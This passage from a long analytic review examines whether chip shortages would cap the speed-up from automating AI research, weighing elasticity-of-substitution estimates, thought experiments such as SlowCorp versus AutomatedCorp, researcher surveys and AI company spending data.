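| Labor the experiment chips could supply if they ran only copies | Best share of chips for copies | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 times today's | 6% | 4.1 |
| 100 times today's | 19% | 2.4 |
| the same as today's | none | 1 |

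Running no copies is best only if each needs so much compute that all the experiment chips together could run at most enough copies to replace the human staff. That seems unlikely, given Chan and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI's inference compute could run at least 2 million automated researchers. If copies need little compute, competition for chips makes little difference, and the speed-up comes close to the ceiling of 5.

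However, the formula counts all competent thinking as useful. Inference Magazine instead describes research as choosing the best available idea for each slot of chip time, with the second-best idea worth nothing. Real research is probably somewhere in between. A copy with mediocre ideas could still find a bug before it ruined an experiment, or stop a failing run early.

Copies may also cost more than current prices suggest. Erdil notes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on harder work. However, Inference Magazine reports that the price of using GPT-4-class models fell about 240-fold in two years, and it lists two ways its forecast could be wrong.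 One is that copies become cheap. The other is that AI becomes much better than people at predicting how experiments will turn out, which would raise output without using more chips. The magazine argues that there is probably little room for such improvement, because some of the world's most capable people already choose which experiments to run.

Lambert adds that people decide who gets the chips. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he describes AI as currently making local improvements that use less than $1 million of resources a day, and he doubts that executives would let it spend billions on its own experiments. Companies could decide otherwise, though. By Inference Magazine's rough shares, moving half of the customers' chips to experiments would quadruple both experiment compute and the ceiling. This would be expensive, but a company might do it if it believed it was close to a decisive lead.

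### Changes of view in 2026

Over the past year, Lambert has come to accept more of the opposing case. In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement), Lambert (2026) accepts that thousands of agents working on measurable problems will bring a large short-term acceleration. He expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times as fast in the near future, but doesn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and intuitions. He also doubts that AI companies can keep spending a constant share of their growing compute on research, especially as they prepare to go public. He would change his mind if AI made foundational breakthroughs that take imagination.

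A few weeks later, Lambert predicted in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that AI would be superhuman at engineering large systems of chips within a few years. This would ease the compute shortage somewhat by getting more experiments out of the same hardware. After a conversation with Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026), Lambert wrote that both of them were very uncertain about where AI is heading.

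Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has also changed his view. In a November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, he gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In 2025 he gave about 10% for a similar event over a whole decade, so the yearly chance he assigns has at least tripled. His median date for full automation is now 2040, whereas in 2025 he expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045.

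He still considers the evidence too weak to make a singularity likely. This remains his biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above 50%. But Patel found that they agreed on more than he had expected, including that their probabilities are not hugely different and that either is high enough that a plan is needed.

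## Why do critics think plentiful AI labor could get round the limit?

Tom Davidson answered Erdil and Barnett the following month, in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks. He calls a shortage of compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion and accepts that it might prevent one. But he doesn't think an elasticity from factories can show what would happen if research labor became almost free. He gives seven reasons, roughly in ascending order of importance. (One of them, that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, depends on how large useful experiments have to be, which is a dispute of its own.)

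### Factories as a guide to AI research

The economic estimates of ρ that Davidson has heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, or σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. They often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and Davidson calls it "truly heroic" to extend the formula to the changes automation could bring. As far as he knows, economists use the CES form for its convenient mathematics and have never tested it over changes that large. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of 5, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher, and Davidson's own preferred values of ρ rely on the same formula.

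Davidson's point about time does favor a higher ceiling. Studies that cover longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, and the Cobb-Douglas formula, which has no ceiling, describes long-run growth well. In 2003 the economist Chad Jones suggested that when labor suddenly becomes plentiful, the extra workers achieve little because firms have the wrong equipment and methods for them. Later the firms invent methods that suit the new mix. Davidson expects the same in AI research, but he thinks very fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of decades.

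A skeptic can doubt that AI research would adapt so quickly, because finding out which low-compute methods work is itself AI research and takes experiments. Economies that adapted over decades were also building new equipment, whereas here the stock of chips stays fixed. Davidson adds an extreme example, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher: an unlimited number of AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, and so simulate an experiment without running it. Davidson knows this isn't feasible. It also wouldn't save compute, because AI researchers run on chips too, and running an AI researcher that does the arithmetic takes far more computation than doing the arithmetic directly.

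Economic studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the best employee and one where everyone was as good as the median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that today's mixed staff is halfway between the two on a log scale, so a staff as good as the best employee would be 2.5 times as fast as today's.

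How much this helps depends on where intelligence enters the formula. If a brilliant researcher does the work of many ordinary ones, intelligence raises L but doesn't raise the ceiling. But if brilliant researchers learn twice as much from each hour of chip time, the effect is the same as doubling K, which doubles the ceiling. The survey suggests that much of the benefit is of this second kind, since Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to choosing better experiments, though that figure is a guess by eight of their friends.

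When ρ is negative in the formula, the scarcest input limits all progress. Davidson's last reason for doubting this picture is that a company doesn't need every kind of AI research to succeed, only one that uses little compute. It could extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, or train new models on the output of old ones. It could also improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Davidson expects the company to take whichever route makes the best use of abundant labor.

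This way round the limit may yield only limited gains, though. Better scaffolding may not turn a human-level system into a vastly superhuman one, and the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe end because AI can improve only some parts of a system. But if AI needs only modest further improvement to become dangerous, limited gains could still be enough to take it through the whole alignment window.

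### Is a low ceiling absurd?

Davidson chooses his numbers mainly through a reductio ad absurdum. If the economic estimates applied to AI research, a compute share of one-half would imply a ceiling on software progress of between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Progress could never exceed that ceiling, even if trillions of maximally intelligent researchers arrived tomorrow. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Those ceilings correspond to a ρ of −0.3 and −0.2, so he rejects nearly all the economic estimates and concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. An earlier Forethought report had assumed exactly 0, which he now considers a bit high.

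The argument depends on a judgment about what superintelligent researchers could do with today's chips. Davidson imagines them shrinking experiments, stopping each one as early as possible, optimizing every layer of the software and having far better ideas for new algorithms. A washing machine factory, he notes, can't do anything equivalent to running a smaller experiment. He reached his view by thinking through such possibilities and talking to AI researchers, and he admits that the question deserves its own post.

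People's intuitions differ widely about how much better than humans AI could be at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least a thousand times better than the best humans. But one AI researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) guessed that near-optimal experiment design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do".

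A skeptic can therefore accept the low ceiling, and Davidson agrees that this reply is viable and worth exploring. On this view, researchers have plenty of good ideas but lack the chips to test them, so a fivefold ceiling on the speed-up doesn't sound absurd. But if a staff made up of today's best researchers would be 2.5 times as fast as the current one, superintelligence could only double that speed, which is an awkward consequence for the skeptic to accept.

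The ρ inferred from a given ceiling also depends on the compute share. With a share of one-third, the ceiling is above 10 even at the factory elasticity, while with a share of two-thirds it is below 10 even at a ρ of −0.2.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. He isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree in their overall conclusions. His definition has become easier to meet. If software improves threefold a year, as Erdil and Barnett thought, a 100,000-fold gain is more than ten years of progress. At Epoch AI's current best guess of tenfold a year, it is five years of progress, so an average fivefold speed-up over the year would be enough.

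### Would the formula have worked in the past?

Greenblatt raised a different objection when Davidson posted the note for discussion. The calculation sets today's labor and compute to 1 and gives them equal weight, but people in a very different situation could do the same with their own labor and compute and would get absurd answers.

In one thought experiment, the world has today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks a tenth as fast as a normal employee. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, the formula implies that no number of superintelligent researchers could work more than about six times as fast as Bob. Today's companies are obviously far faster than that. The formula also treats labor and compute symmetrically, so it implies that modern chips would speed up a company with today's staff but only an abacus by at most sixfold.

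Davidson replied that equal weights would be wrong in both worlds. Bob can't keep up with the chips he already has, so he would pay almost nothing for more, and the company with the abacus would gain almost nothing from another researcher. Real companies pay a lot for both chips and researchers, which suggests that neither is yet a hard limit. The formula supports this reply. If the weights are equal for a company with 1,000 normal researchers, compute's weight in Bob's world is about 2.5%, and the ceiling is more than 10,000 times Bob's speed.

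Greenblatt's historical argument is harder to answer. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition model that helped start the deep learning boom, while the research workforce had grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If labor and compute are strong complements and roughly balanced today, compute must have been very scarce relative to labor when AlexNet came out. With a ρ of −0.4 and a ten-thousandth of today's compute per researcher, doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only 1.5%. Greenblatt doubted that extra researchers ever added so little. He also argued that if labor and compute were strong complements, companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, which he thought was clearly not happening.

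Davidson found this argument compelling, and it made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2 in the simple version of the model. He thought it was weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown so much that a company can't run many more such experiments than it could a decade ago, so the two inputs may never have been far out of balance.

Another commenter answered that compute has also become vastly cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies use more of whatever gets cheaper, so compute per researcher should have risen a lot even if compute and researchers are fairly strong complements. The elasticity (σ) depends on how the rise in compute per researcher compares with the fall in compute's relative price. For example, if compute per researcher rose 10,000-fold while its relative price fell 10,000-fold, σ would be 1. If it took a millionfold fall in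 price to produce the same rise, σ would be 0.67. Estimating the elasticity therefore requires data on prices as well as on growth in compute and staff.

Greenblatt also suggested a version of the skeptical view that would survive his objections, in which more compute always helps but adding labor eventually stops helping, however much compute there is, perhaps because nobody can design the experiments any better. He found this somewhat plausible. But it implies that if a company kept expanding labor and compute together, extra researchers would eventually add nothing, which he found a little crazy and Davidson did not.

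### Slow corporations

Greenblatt turned his point about starting places into a thought experiment. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies. (H100s are a type of AI chip.)

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
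| Their quality | all at the median of a leading AI company | the usual mix after rapid hiring | all at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after automation. A year with 10 million chips is like 50 years with 200,000 chips to researchers who think 50 times as fast. All three companies have the same total compute, so they differ only in labor.

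Greenblatt, the post's main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large, so he expects AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. He challenges anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little to explain the difference. If the speed-up is above 20 times, he expects at least three years' worth of AI progress within a year, even if ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, briefly make a similar argument that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

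However, the skeptics' own formula predicts the difference that Greenblatt finds puzzling. The post allows for workers getting in each other's way. On its assumptions, SlowCorp has roughly 160 times less effective labor than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has roughly 160 times more, before counting differences in quality. If NormalCorp's compute share is one-half, the CES formula gives these results:

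| σ | ρ | SlowCorp is slower by a factor of | AutomatedCorp is faster by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 41 | 3.9 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 23 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The two steps are equal only if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ, is 1. A skeptic who thinks σ is 0.7 should expect SlowCorp to do very badly and AutomatedCorp to disappoint. To infer a large gain at AutomatedCorp from a large loss at SlowCorp, Greenblatt has to assume that labor and compute are not strong complements.

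Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this reply and illustrate it with wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is like this, because compute has grown more than ten-millionfold since AlexNet without either compute or labor becoming useless. He also imagines aliens as slow as SlowCorp's staff. The aliens would be wrong to assume that faster researchers would hardly help them, and humans have no obvious reason to think they are closer to the limit than the aliens are.

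Davidson gave one possible reason in the discussion of his own note, which is that slow aliens with plenty of chips would not ask for more, whereas human researchers constantly do. But he suspected that more chips would help even the aliens, who could use them to search automatically through thousands of designs. He therefore thought the aliens were probably the best argument against a hard limit, though not a decisive one.

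Some commenters questioned the intuition about SlowCorp, which has 625,000 chips per employee but only a week to use them, too short for a normal training run. One commenter argued that much of its trouble would come from using methods designed for a different balance of people and chips. A company that had always had so few people per chip would have automated more of its experiments and found ways to train models in a day. If so, the thought experiment exaggerates the harm from scarce labor, and therefore the benefit of abundant labor. The commenter said he had no intuition about this better-adapted SlowCorp. Another commenter expected a thousand research groups working in parallel to keep rediscovering the same insights, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one.

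### What AI researchers guess

In March 2024 Forethought put a similar scenario to five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In it, 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times the cognitive labor. Compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on additional chips. The researchers estimated how long various amounts of AI progress would take in this scenario.

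| Researcher | Normal time | Time with the copies | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 |

Forethought summarizes the answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. Most of the researchers thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already queuing for compute. Researcher 4 expected a burst of progress that would fade, while researcher 5 expected progress to keep accelerating.

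Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the average answer was about 5. They double it to get the speed-up in software progress alone, because about half of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which the copies would not accelerate. Both sides of the dispute can find support in these two figures. With a compute share of one-half, 900 times the labor gives a speed-up of 4.5 at the factory elasticity (σ = 0.7), which is close to the original average, and 10 at the lower end of Davidson's range (ρ = −0.2), which matches the doubled one.

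The researchers' estimates for specific improvements often contradict their overall estimates. The interviewers also asked how much speed-up would come from eliminating bugs, designing better experiments, running smaller ones and setting better priorities. Researcher 3's lowest figures for these multiply to a speed-up of 400, against an overall estimate of 20. Researcher 5's multiply to about 1.5 at most, against an overall estimate of 3 to 10. The factors overlap, and some apply only to part of a project, so their product needn't match the overall estimate exactly, but these gaps are very large. Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same problem. When they multiplied their guesses for the separate benefits of AI that matched the best human researchers, they got a speed-up of 417, which they felt was too high, so they settled on 25.

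Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated the speed-up less directly. If researchers think 30 times as fast, they have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers with so little compute would work at 22% of their normal pace, and 30 times 22% is a speed-up of about 7. With equal weights, the CES formula gives 10% if σ is 0.7 and 18% if σ is 1. Their guess is higher than both, which implies that σ is above 1 and the speed-up has no ceiling. But the 22% comes largely from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose work probably needs less compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the poll result for this by judgment, then extrapolated it.

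The answers probably also depend on who is asked. Forethought found its five researchers through its own professional networks, and thinks they best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. The company researchers know more about how large experiments work in practice, but people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join those companies.

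These guesses are therefore weak evidence about the elasticity. All five researchers expected steeply diminishing returns from extra labor. Even the most optimistic expected 900 times the labor to make progress only 20 times as fast. But steeply diminishing returns don't show that there is a ceiling. In the Cobb-Douglas case, which has no ceiling, the same labor would make software progress only 30 times as fast.

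## What do data from AI companies say about the elasticity?

AI companies' hiring and spending are more direct evidence of the elasticity than thought experiments. The higher the elasticity, the more companies should shift from researchers to chips as chips become cheaper relative to pay.

Whitfill and Wu used this idea to make the first estimate of the elasticity with data from AI companies instead of factories. They collected yearly figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their tables report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but the years they list for the four companies add up to 25.

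### Reading the elasticity from prices

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company gets its research done as cheaply as possible. In the CES formula, that means:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

K is experiment compute, L is the number of researchers, w is a researcher's pay and p is the price of a unit of compute. If the price of compute halves relative to pay, the company uses four times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much when σ is 0.5.

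σ is the slope of the line on a graph of these two logarithms. Whitfill and Wu let each company have its own starting level, so the slope mostly reflects how each company changed over time. They also assume that AI did none of the research before 2025, an assumption they consider safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make them strong substitutes. With a compute share of one-half, a thousandfold increase in labor would then speed up software progress 330-fold, compared with 4.5-fold at the factory elasticity of 0.7. But an elasticity of 2.58 also implies that today's researchers could keep a third of their present pace without running any experiments, which is hard to believe.

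Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, because raw compute may be the wrong thing to count. If the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, a given amount of compute pays for fewer of them as training runs grow. The second version therefore replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x × (experiment compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale are reliable, x is 1,000. As long as x stays constant, its value doesn't affect the estimate of σ.

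In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, a thousandfold increase in labor would not speed up progress unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

Both results reflect pay's shrinking share of research spending. What this implies about σ depends on whether the other input was getting cheaper or more expensive.

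Suppose a company's training runs and experiment compute both grow 1,000-fold, its staff grows tenfold, and compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay. Each near-frontier experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much relative to pay. The company can still run only as many of these experiments as before, even though it has ten times as many researchers.

| | Counting compute | Counting near-frontier experiments |
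| --- | --- | --- |
| Price relative to pay | falls to a tenth | rises 100-fold |
| Quantity per researcher | rises 100-fold | falls to a tenth |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

In both columns, spending on compute grows tenfold relative to spending on staff. In the first, compute gets cheaper and the company buys so much more that it spends more on compute overall, as it would if compute were a good substitute for staff. In the second, experiments become far more expensive and the company cuts back on them proportionally much less, as it would if it could not do without them.

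Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. That depends on whether small experiments show what will work at frontier scale. They offer one statistical argument for the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the first regression should leave the estimate of σ unchanged, but the estimate changes completely. When they first posted the work online, they said they would choose the second version for this reason if they had to, but they called the logic "far from airtight", because the extra variable could make the estimate worse if both versions are wrong.

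### How far to trust the estimates

The biggest weakness is the figure for experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show whether companies ran more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

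The second regression compares compute per researcher at a given level of training compute. Because experiment compute is assumed to be a third of training compute, only the number of staff can still vary. An estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, a company had about 0.1% more staff when compute was 1% cheaper relative to pay. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but this is partly because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

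Errors in the figures for training compute would push the second estimate down. Staff numbers grew over the decade while compute became cheaper, so if the training figures are noisy, the regression will attribute to prices some of the hiring that accompanied larger training runs. Such errors are likely because Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's notable models and reused the previous year's figure when a company released nothing major.

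One commenter on Whitfill and Wu's post calculated that their method implied about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI, which actually spent at least $1 billion in 2024. Whitfill and Wu correctly replied that such an error does not bias the elasticity estimate if it is unrelated to relative prices, but they agreed that it should make people less confident in the results.

The same reasoning applies to the one-third ratio. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training in 2024. The ratio is this high partly because their estimate counts trial runs as experiments. If the ratio had always been nine, neither estimate of σ would change. But both estimates are probably too low if the ratio rose as chips became cheaper, and too high if it fell.

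The figures for staff and pay are also rough. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' share of the total stayed constant. This is doubtful for OpenAI, which turned from a research laboratory into a large consumer business. They found total staff costs in company accounts only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports. They used cloud rental rates for compute prices, and had to guess which chips each company was using.

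Even with better records, the estimate could be biased by what economists call endogeneity. The method assumes that prices determine the mix of chips and staff, but something else could affect both. If researchers become better at using large amounts of compute, companies will pay them more and also give each of them more chips, even if chips are a poor substitute for thinking. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using only the changes in relative prices that they could predict from skilled workers' pay in each company's area, and the results barely changed. But local pay also rose over the decade, so this check does little to separate the effect of prices from the effects of everything else that was growing.

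They also tried other subsets of the data and other ways of measuring prices.

| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Prices predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

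Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 is below 1, so calculating compute prices differently is enough to turn strong substitutes into mild complements. (The practical difference from σ = 1 is small, since the speed ceiling would still be above 300 with a compute share of one-half.) The estimate for 2020 onward is also too imprecise to rule out values below 1. The second column is more consistent, but most of its rows probably share the errors described above.

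Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the data, based on their own judgment of data quality. This raised the standard error of the second estimate to 0.42, which puts the top of the 95% range at about 0.7, the same as the elasticity from factories. So even if near-frontier experiments are the right input, the data are compatible with a maximum speed-up anywhere from none to fivefold.

The online discussion raised two more problems. The first is that better algorithms may let the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu agreed that, if so, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than they assumed, and their first estimate is wrong. Correcting it moves σ toward 1. In the imaginary company above, a tenfold gain in software efficiency would make effective compute per researcher rise 1,000-fold while its price fell 100-fold, so σ would be 1.5 instead of 2. The gain cancels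 out in their second estimate because it makes experiments and frontier training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

The second problem is that AI companies may not minimize their costs. A commenter guessed that doubling its researchers would multiply Anthropic's output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18, yet Anthropic spends more on chips. A company that was minimizing costs would spend more on whichever input had the larger effect. Whitfill and Wu accepted that their model might be too simple here, since hiring very quickly is expensive and large buyers may get discounts on chips.

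These data don't show whether σ is above or below 1. Whitfill and Wu seem to agree, since they call their findings "inconclusive" in a 2026 paper with Cunningham. Data from more recent years will not help much without a new method, because AI now does some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run its coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Any new estimate would have to treat those agents as a third input.

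### What OpenAI's budget implies

Spending data can also help show whether, if σ is 1, the returns to software research are high enough for progress to keep accelerating. Ho and Whitfill estimated these returns, r, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research inputs at OpenAI since late 2022. They estimated that OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold and its software efficiency threefold.

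To combine the two inputs, they needed the compute share. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, including their stock, and using a broader measure of research and development raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill took the middle, 0.67, which gives:

r = ln 3 ÷ (0.67 × ln 3.7 + 0.33 × ln 2.3) ≈ 0.95

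This value of r is just under 1, so progress would gradually slow down even if compute were not a constraint. The Cobb-Douglas adjustment for fixed compute divides r by three, to about 0.3.

A few months later, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho guessed that software progress is closer to tenfold a year, and said this should raise estimates of r several-fold. In the formula above it only doubles r, to 2.0, because r depends on the logarithm of the growth. Dividing by three gives a corrected figure of about 0.7, still below the threshold of 1. Ho did not do this recalculation himself, and his growth estimate is very uncertain. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, which gives corrected figures from 0.2 to 1.1. The corrected figure reaches 1 when software progress is about 32-fold a year.

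The recalculated r could be too low or too high. OpenAI also uses ideas from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including academia would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. But Ho suspects that much of the measured software progress came from training larger models, in which case r is too high. Although he expects compute to be a strong constraint, he gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year. Davidson gives 10–40% for a similar event.

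Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the number of published papers in three fields. Chan and colleagues report these central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for the highest. Dividing by three again puts all the central estimates below 1. The average λ in these estimates is oddly high, at 1.4. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, even though researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues used a λ of 1.4 to calculate that progress could reach ten times its present pace in about a year and a half. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, the same calculation gives nearly two years.

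Sholto Douglas's guess about Google's Gemini program, quoted by Inference Magazine, implies an output elasticity of about 0.7 for compute. This is close to Ho and Whitfill's compute share of 0.67, and the two should match if σ is 1 and companies spend their money well.

But the guess only weakly constrains σ. A fivefold speed-up from ten times the compute implies a σ of about 0.8 if the compute share is 0.75, but about 1.8 if the share is 0.59. Given Ho and Whitfill's uncertainty about OpenAI's budget, Douglas's remark could therefore be evidence for either complements or substitutes.

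### Different quantities called σ

Three unrelated numbers in this debate are close to 0.7: the elasticity of substitution (σ) in factories, the compute share at OpenAI, and the output elasticity implied by Douglas's guess. Only the first is a value of σ, and a σ of 0.7 implies a speed ceiling. A compute share of 0.7 is compatible with any σ.

Even among true elasticities of substitution, economists use the same letter for quite different pairs of inputs. The factory figure is for labor and machinery. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labor markets in developing countries, gives Oberfield and Raval's later estimate as 0.5 to 0.7 and notes that it doesn't specifically concern AI. (At 0.5, the ceiling would be 2 instead of 5.)

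In other models, σ measures how easily one kind of work can substitute for another. Tadepalli separates research tasks that AI can do from those that still need humans. Kwa, a researcher at METR, separates writing code from the rest of a researcher's job. The economists Jones and Tonetti apply σ to all the tasks in an economy and find that slowly improving "weak links" hold back growth even after most tasks are automated.

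| Inputs compared | Value of σ | Source | If σ is low, what limits progress? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor and machinery in American factories | 0.5–0.7 | Oberfield and Raval | Machinery |
| Cognitive labor and experiment compute | 2.58, or 0.89 with other compute prices | Whitfill and Wu | Chips |
| Cognitive labor and near-frontier experiments | about 0 | Whitfill and Wu | Large experiments |
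| Automated and human-only research tasks | between 0 and 1, by assumption | Tadepalli | Tasks AI can't do |
| Code and other research work | several values, including 1 | Kwa | Work other than coding |
| Tasks across the economy | below 1 | Jones and Tonetti | Tasks that improve slowly |

These values are not interchangeable, because limits from tasks AI can't yet do disappear once it can do the whole job, while a shortage of chips remains. It is therefore consistent to believe both that research tasks are strong complements and that clever researchers could manage with very little compute.

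Davidson's warning about extrapolating an elasticity to very large changes also applies to these models. Cunningham (2025) gives a formula for how much total output rises when AI speeds up some tasks, but when the time savings are large, he would prefer to trace how people reallocate their time at each level of speed-up. The equivalent for AI research would be to observe what researchers do at many ratios of labor to compute.

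### Experiments that could measure it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and would now learn more from experiments. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to groups of researchers and measuring how much software progress each group makes. Random assignment would remove the endogeneity problem, since a group's budget would no longer depend on its talent or on how promising its project looked. They also propose testing how much software progress comes from better data, and whether algorithms that succeed in small training runs also succeed in large ones.

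They don't expect experiments to settle everything, because testing an idea at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and only a few companies have that much. A reader of the proposal doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and suggested studying what stops AI from doing researchers' work, such as its need for large amounts of data.

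Whitfill and Wu said in their August 2025 paper that they planned to run randomized trials to measure σ. In September 2026, such trials were still among the data that Cunningham and colleagues wanted AI companies to provide. They say randomly varying both labor and compute in a trial is expensive, and they cite no completed trial, though a company could have run one privately. Cunningham and Whitfill, who both work at METR, write in a 2026 note on the paper that AI companies have recently released a lot of useful data about automated research but could release much more.

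The wish list also includes cheaper options. One is to use AI labor in place of human labor in the trial. The cheapest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the answers would reveal much more about the compute share than about σ, because the different values of σ give almost the same prediction for a doubling. With a compute share of one-half and compute fixed, the CES formula predicts these speed-ups:

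| Increase in labor | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 32 | 330 |

Managers can't reliably tell a 38% improvement from a 41% one, so a useful trial has to change the ratio of labor to compute at least tenfold. The cheapest way to do that is to take compute away. Under the formula, a team with a tenth of its usual compute would work at 24% of its normal pace if σ is 0.7, 32% if σ is 1 and 46% if σ is 2.58. The trial would have to last long enough for the team to find methods that suit a small compute budget, and the team could not use discoveries made by colleagues who still had their usual compute. AI agents would allow much larger changes in the ratio, since a company can run a thousand times as many agents on a problem but can't hire a thousand times as many people. The result would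 then depend on how good those agents were at research.

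## Do small experiments show what will work at frontier scale?

Whitfill and Wu's opposite estimates leave open how large an experiment has to be before researchers can trust its result.

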